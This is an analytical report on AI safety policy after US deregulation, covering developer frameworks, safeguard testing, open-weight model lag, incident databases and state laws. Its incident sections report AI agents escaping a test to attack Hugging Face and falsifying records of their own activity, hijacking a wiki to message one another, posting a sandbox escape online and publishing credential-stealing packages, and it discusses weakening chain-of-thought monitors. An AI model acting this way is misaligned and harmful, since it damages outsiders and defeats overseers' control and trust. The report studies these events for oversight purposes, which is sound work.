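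The rule for "Critical" models is nearly circular. OpenAI may resume development once it has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical" standard, but the policy doesn't set that standard. In April 2025, the company expected to update the policy before any model reached the "Critical" level. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after deciding that Astra might have reached that level, it still described the update as future work.

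In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. OpenAI called such cases an aspiration, because new and unexpected behavior can appear at each level of ability. Despite this difficulty, a company can still state in advance what evidence would persuade it to resume training.

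Security for model weights is the main exception. RAND has described five security levels, defined by the kind of attacker a company could keep out, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to them. A standard for misuse could work similarly. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model until expert testers needed at least 100 hours to get past its safeguards and its monitors caught 99% of simulated attacks. Critics could dispute these thresholds but would still know when the developer had met them.

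### The strength of safeguards

Government testers already collect some figures of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two models released six months apart, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says experts needed minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards and hours to defeat the later model's, about 40 times as much effort.

This is a real improvement. The need for several hours of expert work will put off most casual users and gives a monitoring team more time to notice someone who keeps trying. It is a much smaller obstacle to an organized group with skilled members. The comparison also covers only two models and certain kinds of malicious request. AISI found that safeguards varied in strength between models and that every system it tested had weaknesses.

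The report covers models released through October 2025, so the stronger safeguards probably date from after the deregulation began. This is some evidence against the claim that developers let their safeguards weaken once the federal government stopped pressing for them. The evidence is only modest because a single careful company could account for the whole difference, and because companies also want to avoid the scandal of helping a terrorist.

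Other protections have become weaker. InfoQ reports that, according to Astra's system card, monitors have become substantially worse at detecting problems from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's controls on Astra relied partly on such monitors. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that a model's reasoning does not always reflect its motives accurately, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A company can therefore add safeguards and still fall behind if its new model is harder to monitor than the old one.

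### The spread to open-weight models

Safeguards on a closed model lose much of their value once attackers can download an equally capable model and remove its protections. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

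AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from technically minded novice to expert with a decade of experience. In the second, a model had to carry out a long attack on a simulated network by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier on the short tasks. On the 32-step attack it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the longer attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. It is also unclear whether a model that stalls partway lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

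On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models including GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "High" for hacking. The protected period for that ability may therefore have lasted only about four months. That figure is best read as the low end of the range, because AISI did not design its tests around OpenAI's threshold, and open-weight models were weaker at automating a complete attack, which is one way to reach that threshold.

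If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, a company that finishes its safeguards two months after releasing a model gets only two to five months of protection before an open-weight model matches it. The same lag would put an open-weight match for Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and one for Astra between January and April 2027. These dates are guesses, and AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

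Attackers also benefit from lower prices. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so the same budget would pay for about 45 times as many attempts. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of the open-weight models. The true gap may be slightly smaller than the estimate, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of those models.

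Epoch AI reaches a similar figure for general ability. On its index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Comparisons between individual models are much less precise. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap so much that either model could be better. An index of general ability may also miss a specific danger. A model could trail by four months overall but by a year in biology, and AISI's hacking tests would not reveal that difference either.

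The shrinking lag is weak evidence that the deregulation raised risk. AISI's trends report found that the gap in general ability had been narrowing for two years by late 2025, so the change began before Trump returned to office. The leading open-weight models in AISI's comparison also come from Chinese developers, whom American reporting rules would not have covered. And the lag could shrink without attackers getting a dangerous ability any sooner, for example if American companies slowed down while Chinese developers kept their pace.

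### Moving the threshold

A developer can also shorten its measured delay by changing its policy. Suppose a model crosses a threshold in March and the company needs until June to build the required safeguards, a delay of three months. If the company raises the threshold above the model's capabilities in April, the recorded delay shrinks to one month or disappears, even though the public is no safer.

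OpenAI allowed for a change of this kind in April 2025. If a rival releases a model with a "High" or "Critical" ability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. It reasons that such a release could greatly increase the danger in the world and make its own safeguards less effective. For example, refusing to help with a cyberattack prevents less harm if anyone can already get that help from another company's model.

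OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches conditions to the clause. The company would first have to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The conditions are better than nothing, especially the public acknowledgment, but being more protective than a rival is a low standard. If testers needed one hour to defeat the rival's safeguards and 20 hours to defeat OpenAI's, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they took only two hours to defeat and still meet that condition.

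When deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's safety group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. This part of the policy is less conspicuous but may matter more. The policy does not attach the same conditions to this judgment, so a careless rival could influence OpenAI's standards without OpenAI publicly adjusting them. Open-weight models could have the same effect, because once one matches a closed model, the closed model's developer can argue that its own safeguards no longer achieve much.

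An ability also drops out of this measure if a company stops setting thresholds for it. In the same update, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under this policy because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of topics for further research. OpenAI argued that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside classified settings. Both reasons are defensible, but neither ability now has a "High" threshold that a model could cross.

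Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it later "dialed back that language," according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The change, made in February 2026, removed the company's unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

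That argument is reasonable if one company's pause has no influence on its rivals. It is less convincing if other developers or officials would treat the pause as a sign that the danger was real. The commitment was also most valuable in the case the argument describes, when competition puts a company that stops at a disadvantage. If a company promises to pause only when its rivals do too, outsiders have little reason to expect a pause.

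In August 2026, the two companies did not act as their policies might suggest. OpenAI, which had given itself room to adjust to rivals, paused some of its work. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the misaligned behavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web reports that Anthropic supported this claim with a 186-page risk report. Anthropic may have been right, since a company with better safeguards has less need to stop. But without a shared standard for adequate safeguards, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that keeps working should have paused.

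Both policy changes came while the 2025 deregulation was in effect, and critics could see them as the response they had predicted to weaker federal pressure. The companies themselves cited competitors. The two explanations overlap, because a rule that applied to every American developer would have left a careful company at less of a disadvantage. But Biden's order had required only reports, so it would not have stopped a rival from releasing a model without safeguards.

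To detect whether developers have moved their thresholds, researchers can apply one fixed threshold to every model, whatever the developer's current policy. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology is useful in this respect because it compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, so it does not rise as people get used to better AI.

### Thresholds and real danger

Even a threshold that stays fixed can be set at the wrong level. Anthropic and OpenAI turned on their biology safeguards in mid-2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help people with limited training make a weapon. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested a related question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of that period made no significant difference to whether participants completed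 a core set of biology tasks.

Written tests had suggested a larger effect. In AISI's research, non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment, compared with people who had only the internet. Both results can be true because a novice with a good plan may still not know how to handle cells without contaminating them, or recognize which part of an experiment has gone wrong. Thresholds that rely on written tests could therefore signal danger too early.

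The trial does not show that the models were harmless. Suppose 10% of novices could finish the tasks without AI and 20% could finish with it. A trial of 153 people, split evenly into two groups, would more than half the time fail to detect that difference. The average novice may also be the wrong person to study, because a catastrophe could come from one unusually talented or persistent attacker. And the models of late 2026 are much more capable than those in the trial.

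If the trial is right about mid-2025 models, the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent arrived before the danger they were meant to prevent, so the true delay was negative. In that case, the filters refused some users' legitimate biology questions for no benefit, but the companies gained time to find weaknesses in the filters before they were needed. Hacking is more worrying because Astra built working attacks on real software during its tests. OpenAI's "Critical" rating therefore does not depend on guesses about what a novice could do with good advice.

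## Are serious AI incidents becoming more common?

Recorded AI incidents rose by 55% in 2025, but most had little to do with catastrophic risk, and the use of AI probably grew faster. Cases of AI agents breaking into outside computer systems are more worrying and almost certainly became more common in 2026. Nobody can say by how much, because no public source has counted them consistently since before the deregulation.

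### How the public databases find cases

Most published figures come from the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020 and is modeled on the records that transport agencies keep of crashes and failures. People submit news reports of possible incidents. Editors then decide whether AI played a large enough part for an event to be included, and combine reports of the same event into one case. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, relies on the database because its records are stable, but warns that the database overrepresents English-language media and highly visible events.

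The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that automatically gathers cases from news in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database had for all of 2025. By October, the monitor listed about 18,100 incidents and "hazards," meaning events that could lead to harm. The hazard category is very broad, and in September it included a warning from China's minister of state security about AI and national security.

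MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's cases by type and severity. It doesn't look for new cases, so it has the same gaps as the database and can't independently confirm a trend. Severity matters most for catastrophic risk, but it is hard to rate. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the severity of 10 incidents, and their agreement scored only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models matched the experts' final ratings at least as well as the experts had matched each other, which is a low standard.

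### The increase in 2025

Stanford HAI reports 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 129, or 55%. A simple check treats incidents as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. The difference between the two yearly totals then has a standard error of √(233 + 362), or about 24. The actual difference is 5.3 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than once in a million times. Incidents often cluster, which increases chance variation, but even if they all came in batches of five, the difference would be 2.4 standard errors.

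The increase in recorded reports is therefore real, but AI may not have become more harmful. In the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), the database's editor, Daniel Atherton, attributed part of the rise to closer media scrutiny. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which fits this explanation. But that share would also fall if newspapers published more AI stories on other topics, such as AI companies' stock prices.

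AI use has also grown. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, so its user base grew about 2.8-fold a year on average. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion users across all of the company's products. The table uses these numbers as a rough measure of AI use. Its last two rows compare the monthly rate of new database entries with the rate in August to October 2025.

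| Comparison | Growth in recorded cases | Growth in users | Change in cases per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.55-fold | About 2.8-fold | Down about 45% |
| Autumn 2025 to May–July 2026 | 1.47-fold | About 1.5-fold | Down about 2% |
| Autumn 2025 to August–mid-November 2026 | About 1.8-fold | About 1.5-fold | Up about 19% |

The entries for 2025 and 2026 come from the AI Incident Database's quarterly roundups. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) listed 101 new cases for August to October 2025. By mid-November 2026, the database's case numbers had reached 1828, about 210 higher than at the end of July.

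User numbers are a poor denominator for many of these cases. Someone can lose money to a fake video without using AI, and a robotaxi's risk of a crash depends on how far it drives. Users also do more with AI than they did in 2024, particularly through agents. The share of organizations using AI would be an even worse denominator. It is already 88%, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*, so it can rise by at most 12 percentage points, however much more those organizations use AI.

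The world can become more dangerous even as the rate of incidents per user falls, because catastrophic risk depends on the total number of incidents. If each user causes half as many incidents but there are four times as many users, the total doubles. Dividing incidents by use only helps to separate the effect of policy from the effect of growth in use.

### A worked example: May to July 2026

The database's editors added 148 cases in this period, 36% more than in the previous three months. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that one cluster of cases came partly from a deliberate search. After seeing reports of fake media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched local coverage for earlier cases that foreign journalists had missed.

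Fifteen of the 148 titles concern Kosovo. Without them, the increase over the previous quarter would be 22% instead of 36%. Fourteen of them are among the 25 cases in the political category, so someone who charted that category could easily mistake an editor's research project for a worldwide surge in election interference. Removing the Kosovo cases doesn't fully correct the comparison, because Atherton had done similar searches of Balkan news in the previous quarter, when the database gained 109 cases.

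Any comparison between years also depends on when someone makes it and how long the editors have had to search each year. About 40 of the 148 events happened in 2025, and adding them would raise that year's total from 362 to just over 400. If the 2024 total stayed the same, the increase for 2025 would be about 73% rather than 55%. However, the editors keep adding cases from 2024 too.

| Editorial group | Cases added, May–July 2026 |
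|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political and civic influence | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or bad advice | 11 |
| Agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 11 |
| Decisions by police and other public bodies | 8 |
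| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Many of these events seriously harmed the people involved, but few resemble the early stages of a catastrophe. The most relevant group, agents and cybersecurity, makes up only 7% of the total. Two of the 148 cases involved frontier models whose actions reached the outside world during a developer's tests.

Counting incidents also ignores how bad they are. The same batch includes a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, reportedly involving an AI targeting system, and a photography competition in Inner Mongolia that gave first prize to an AI-generated image. Each counts as one incident. A year with 300 fake advertisements would look worse by this measure than a year with 200 and a major attack on a power grid.

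### Incidents that AI agents caused

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is much closer to the dangers in this debate. OpenAI's models had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, roughly 1,200 agents were involved and 700 took part in the attack. Some falsified records of their own activity. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

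Several similar cases came to light in 2026:

- In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another.
- In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reportedly posted details of a way out of its test environment on public websites.
- In May, OpenAI agents flooded a public library of software for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.
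- On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three real-world incidents from its own hacking tests, one of several announcements listed by Girard, in *Agents*.
- In late October, agents operated by the testing firm Trajectory Labs attempted attacks on Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff.

The known damage from these cases was limited, but they are small examples of a loss of control, because the agents acted against outsiders in ways their operators had not intended. A model needs hacking skills to break into a company, so incidents like these have almost certainly become more common as models have improved. This conclusion relies on what the models can do rather than on a count of incidents, so it would hold even if reporting had changed a great deal.

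The number of known cases is a much worse guide. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of possible security incidents. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, contrasted this with the "dozens" that had been public a few days earlier. The number rose so quickly because people had searched more thoroughly, not because agents had become hundreds of times more dangerous. The searchers may also have been counting something different, since most of the episodes are not known to have caused real-world harm. The AI Incident Database counts the Hugging Face break-in as one case, but counting each agent in the attack would give 700.

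Deliberate attacks by people using AI are somewhat better documented. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of such attacks and grades the evidence for each. The table also shows in how many attacks AI acted at least partly by itself, rather than only assisting a person.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did part or all of the attack itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
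| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 |

At the 2026 rate, a full year would bring about 200 attacks, 2.5 times as many as in 2025. Attacks in which AI did some of the work itself would reach about 90, nearly seven times as many as in 2025. Both counts grew faster than the number of AI users, so this series is better evidence of a real increase than the general databases. It still depends on what companies and journalists publish. Only 57 of the 289 attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers, and one AI company could add many cases by starting to publish its investigations.

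Reported attacks grew more than fivefold in 2024, threefold in 2025 and 2.5-fold in 2026, with no break when the deregulation began. If looser federal policy had made attacks much easier, growth should have sped up, but it slowed. This is only mild evidence against a large effect, because growth rates from a base of five cases are unreliable and better models could have hidden a small change in either direction. Attacks that AI partly carries out by itself have also appeared, but improving capabilities could explain them at least as well as a change in policy.

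The agents' accidents are also hard to connect to the 2025 measures because many happened after federal policy had begun to change again in spring 2026. Critics could fairly reply that developers had set up their test environments and monitoring earlier, when they expected little scrutiny. To test that explanation, researchers would need to know how often agents escaped from comparable tests in 2024, but no public source provides that figure.

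### Software vulnerabilities

Counts of software vulnerabilities are much larger and more standardized than counts of AI incidents. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reported more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

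The total number of recorded vulnerabilities is a misleading measure of danger because defenders also look for flaws. If a company uses AI to find and repair 1,000 flaws in its own software, the total rises even though the software becomes safer. Unrecorded flaws are often more dangerous, since the software's maker doesn't know to fix them.

Although the share of flaws that attackers used is stable, the number would have doubled along with the total. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers used, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. The figure for 2026 could also rise, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws that researchers reported in the autumn. Attackers seem to be keeping up with the growing number of discoveries, but most exploited flaws lead to ordinary crime, and the count doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI.

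### Compulsory reports in California and Europe

A legal duty to report incidents could solve some of these problems, because the count would no longer depend on what journalists notice. Such duties are new, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the European Union had adopted them for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Biden's order did not require incident reports, so the United States had no count based on mandatory reports for the deregulation to interrupt.

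California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger of death or injury. These reports are exempt from public records requests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The public gets only an annual anonymized summary, and the law's first year had not ended by early December 2026.

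The summary may leave out the most informative cases. The Institute for Law & AI points out that three of the law's four categories apply only after physical harm. The theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, and another category requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the developer judges that this shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover OpenAI's July incident. California could therefore accurately report zero incidents for a year that included the Hugging Face break-in.

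The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay." Its voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not clearly cover a cybersecurity breach that causes no physical damage, though the European Commission's non-binding guidelines include serious breaches.

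OpenAI told European regulators about the Hugging Face incident. It also filed a report on the German wiki, though the European Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI did not report the incident involving Ruby packages. The public knows of at least two reports from one company, but not how many reports regulators have received or what share of incidents they cover. Outside researchers, rather than OpenAI or the regulators, discovered the activity on the wiki, and a legal duty to report can't reveal incidents that the developer hasn't noticed.

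Both systems may soon produce more reports for reasons unrelated to danger. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026, which gives them a stronger reason to report doubtful cases. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a broader definition that would cover incidents like the one in July. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). These changes would make the reports more useful to regulators, but a jump in reports in 2027 would then mainly reflect that more events qualified.

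### Near misses and better reporting

Near misses are valuable because they happen much more often than disasters. Suppose one in 1,000 escapes from a test environment leads to a catastrophe, and the number of escapes doubles from 50 to 100 a year. The expected number of catastrophes rises from 0.05 to 0.10 a year, a change too small to detect by waiting for catastrophes. But the increase in escapes would be about four standard errors, so a researcher with complete reports could see within two years that the danger had probably doubled.

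Aviation is the usual model for AI incident reporting. Its reporting systems can shield people from punishment when they report a problem, which gives pilots and mechanics less reason to hide mistakes. The Institute for Law & AI recommends similar protection for AI developers in Europe, and compulsory reporting of near misses in California. Without a legal duty to report, the company that discloses the most looks the most dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic have published embarrassing details about their own models, but a rival that published nothing could have had just as many incidents.

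The share of incidents that developers report also has to stay stable for the counts to reveal a trend. Suppose there are 200 escapes in one year and developers report 10% of them, for an official count of 20. The next year there are half as many escapes, but a new law raises the reporting rate to 60%, so the official count triples to 60. A successful reporting law will usually make the problem appear to worsen in its first years, and critics of either policy could misuse the figures.

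One remedy is to estimate how many incidents the reports miss. Booth describes a project that would use methods from disease surveillance to interpret AI incident data. One such method compares two independent lists of incidents. Suppose developers' monitors find 40 incidents, outside researchers find 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The monitors then caught half of the incidents that the researchers found. If they caught the same share of all incidents, the true total would be about 80. This estimate will be too low if both groups tend to notice the same obvious cases, but it is better than assuming that either list is complete.

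A series that could help settle the dispute over deregulation would follow these rules:

- **Severe cases only.** One count would cover actual harm, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage. A separate count would cover serious near misses, such as a model that breaks into an outside system without its operator's approval, or the theft of a frontier model's weights.
- **A fixed definition.** The categories should describe observable events and apply to every model, whether or not the developer has released it. If the definition has to change, officials should publish counts under both versions for at least a year.
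- **One operation, one incident.** An attack by 700 agents with a shared goal would count once, with its size recorded separately.
- **The date of the event.** Researchers should wait equally long before comparing years, so that late discoveries don't favor one of them.
- **A matching measure of use.** Misuse by customers could be divided by the amount of work that models do for them. Accidents should be divided by the hours that agents run, including in training and internal tests, because the Hugging Face incident had nothing to do with the number of ChatGPT users.
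- **The source of each discovery.** Recording whether the developer, the victim or an outsider found the incident would show when better detection was driving the count.

The series would also need to go back to 2023 or 2024. Developers could run their current detectors on whatever logs they have kept from those years. If escapes per agent-hour rose in 2025 among models of similar ability, critics would have evidence that developers had become less careful. If the rate rose only when a more capable model arrived, the model's greater capability would be the better explanation.

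## Have state AI safety laws survived federal pressure?

The state laws that matter most for catastrophic risk have survived so far. By late 2026 California, New York and Illinois had laws on frontier AI, although only California's had taken effect. Federal pressure worked better on bills that had not yet passed. A bill in Tennessee, for example, lost its rules for frontier models after the White House intervened.

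State laws are an indicator of how much the 2025 deregulation changed in practice, because they could replace the federal rules that Trump revoked or prevented.

No state had a law on catastrophic AI risk in January 2025, so "survived" is slightly misleading. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had vetoed the most ambitious attempt, SB 1047, four months earlier. All three frontier laws passed during Trump's second term, so states regulated frontier AI more in December 2026 than before the deregulation began.

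### What the frontier laws require

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and send California summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and violations can cost up to $1 million each.

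California's law lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check (Ziosi 2026, *Trust but Verify*). A developer that promises little can therefore comply easily. The law's main advantage is that a large developer can't quietly abandon its promises, because it must publish any major change to its safety framework and explain why.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, days after Trump's order against state AI laws. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a blog post that quotes the statute, the act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. Large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must publish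 reports on their models and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law.

Illinois copied parts of both laws in SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that the bill passed almost unanimously and, unlike the other two, requires an independent auditor to check whether developers comply with their own policies.

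The table compares the duty that Trump revoked with the California and New York laws.

| Duty on large frontier developers | Biden's order, until January 2025 | California, since January 2026 | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell officials about planned training | Yes | No | No |
| Disclose safety tests | Results go to the Commerce Department | Public report on each model | Public report on each model |
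| Publish a safety framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | None specified | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The state laws are stricter than Biden's order in most respects, and they give the public information that the order would have kept inside the government. But they don't require advance notice of large training runs, and a public report usually contains less detail than a confidential one. State officials are less able than federal agencies to judge whether a test result would help someone build a weapon, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

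From January 20, 2025, to January 1, 2026, no American law specifically required frontier developers to report on the safety of their models. If the deregulation reduced the information available to officials, the effect should have been greatest during that period.

### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. Its strongest action against a frontier developer came on November 16, 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta accuses the company of deceiving people about its safety practices and of creating a "public nuisance" by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged conduct. OpenAI replied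 that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified.

Neither accusation depends on SB 53. States can bring such cases under general nuisance and deception laws, so a count of AI laws understates the states' power over developers. But these suits usually follow an accident, while SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence beforehand. A year of published frameworks and model reports may do more to prevent a catastrophe than a large penalty after one.

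New York can't enforce the RAISE Act until January, but it has begun preparing. The state's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened its registration website on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). These steps make it less likely that the law will go unenforced, but an office that hired its first full-time employee three months before enforcement begins will probably struggle to examine several frontier developers in its first year.

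### Colorado's law on discrimination

Colorado's 2024 AI Act had little to do with catastrophic risk, though people often cite the state as proof that federal pressure works. The law tried to prevent "algorithmic discrimination," for example by software that unfairly rejects job applicants or borrowers. A company could comply with it even if its model helped someone make a pathogen.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado rewrote the law before any court had ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new law relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements."

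The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but the law had met resistance before they were filed. Polis had signed the original with reservations, businesses had lobbied against it, and legislators had postponed it in 2025. The original law was due to take effect in June 2026 but never did.

### Federal pressure from Congress and the courts

Supporters of deregulation first tried to block state AI laws through Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the provision. Senators liked state regulation less than the margin suggests, since even Ted Cruz, the provision's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

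Trump tried again on December 11, 2025 with Executive Order 14365. The order directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with "onerous" laws would lose the federal broadband money left over after they had paid to build networks. California seemed to have the most to lose, because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

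The administration was slow to carry out these threats. Commerce missed its 90-day deadline of March 11, 2026, to publish its list, according to *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. In June, ABC News reported no sign that the White House had withheld money or gone to court against a state's AI law. The report about court action seems to conflict with the Justice Department's role in the Colorado case, unless it covers only lawsuits that the government started.

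The department intervened again in August to support xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on software that creates fake nude images, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported. Neither this case nor the Colorado case involved catastrophic risk. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement arguing that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's, which it used as its example. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that Colorado had already repealed that law. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt any state law.

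The frontier laws therefore avoided the most visible attacks, perhaps partly because they are harder to challenge. Requiring companies to publish and follow their own safety policies burdens them less than regulating what their models produce. Challenging the laws is also politically awkward, since the administration shut off access to an Anthropic model over a security risk in June 2026 and would have had trouble arguing that California was wrong to worry about such risks.

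In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a broader group, the Super Intelligence Task Force, named after Trump told agencies in September to call AI "super intelligence." Stanciuc (2026), in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*, reported that the new group would absorb the unit that challenges state laws. It also prosecutes people and companies that use AI for fraud. On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for judging the compliance programs of companies that develop or use AI. The merger might mean that suing states has become a lower priority, but the department has not said how many people will work on those lawsuits.

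### Lobbying of state legislators

Quiet lobbying seems to have affected catastrophic risk more than the lawsuits have. The clearest case is Tennessee's SB 2171. On March 24, 2026, its sponsor, Republican state senator Ken Yager, told a committee that the bill would protect children by regulating both frontier models and companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Two weeks later, Yager supported an amendment that removed the rules for frontier models. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* attributes the change to White House intervention.

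The timing and the choice of what to cut are both persuasive evidence that federal pressure changed the bill. Trump's order exempted child safety laws, and the chatbot rules stayed in the bill. If Yager had faced only general opposition to regulation, both halves would have been at risk. MultiState describes a pattern in which the White House blocks safety requirements like California's but lets states regulate chatbots to protect children. Frontier AI bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah also stalled or changed after federal pressure.

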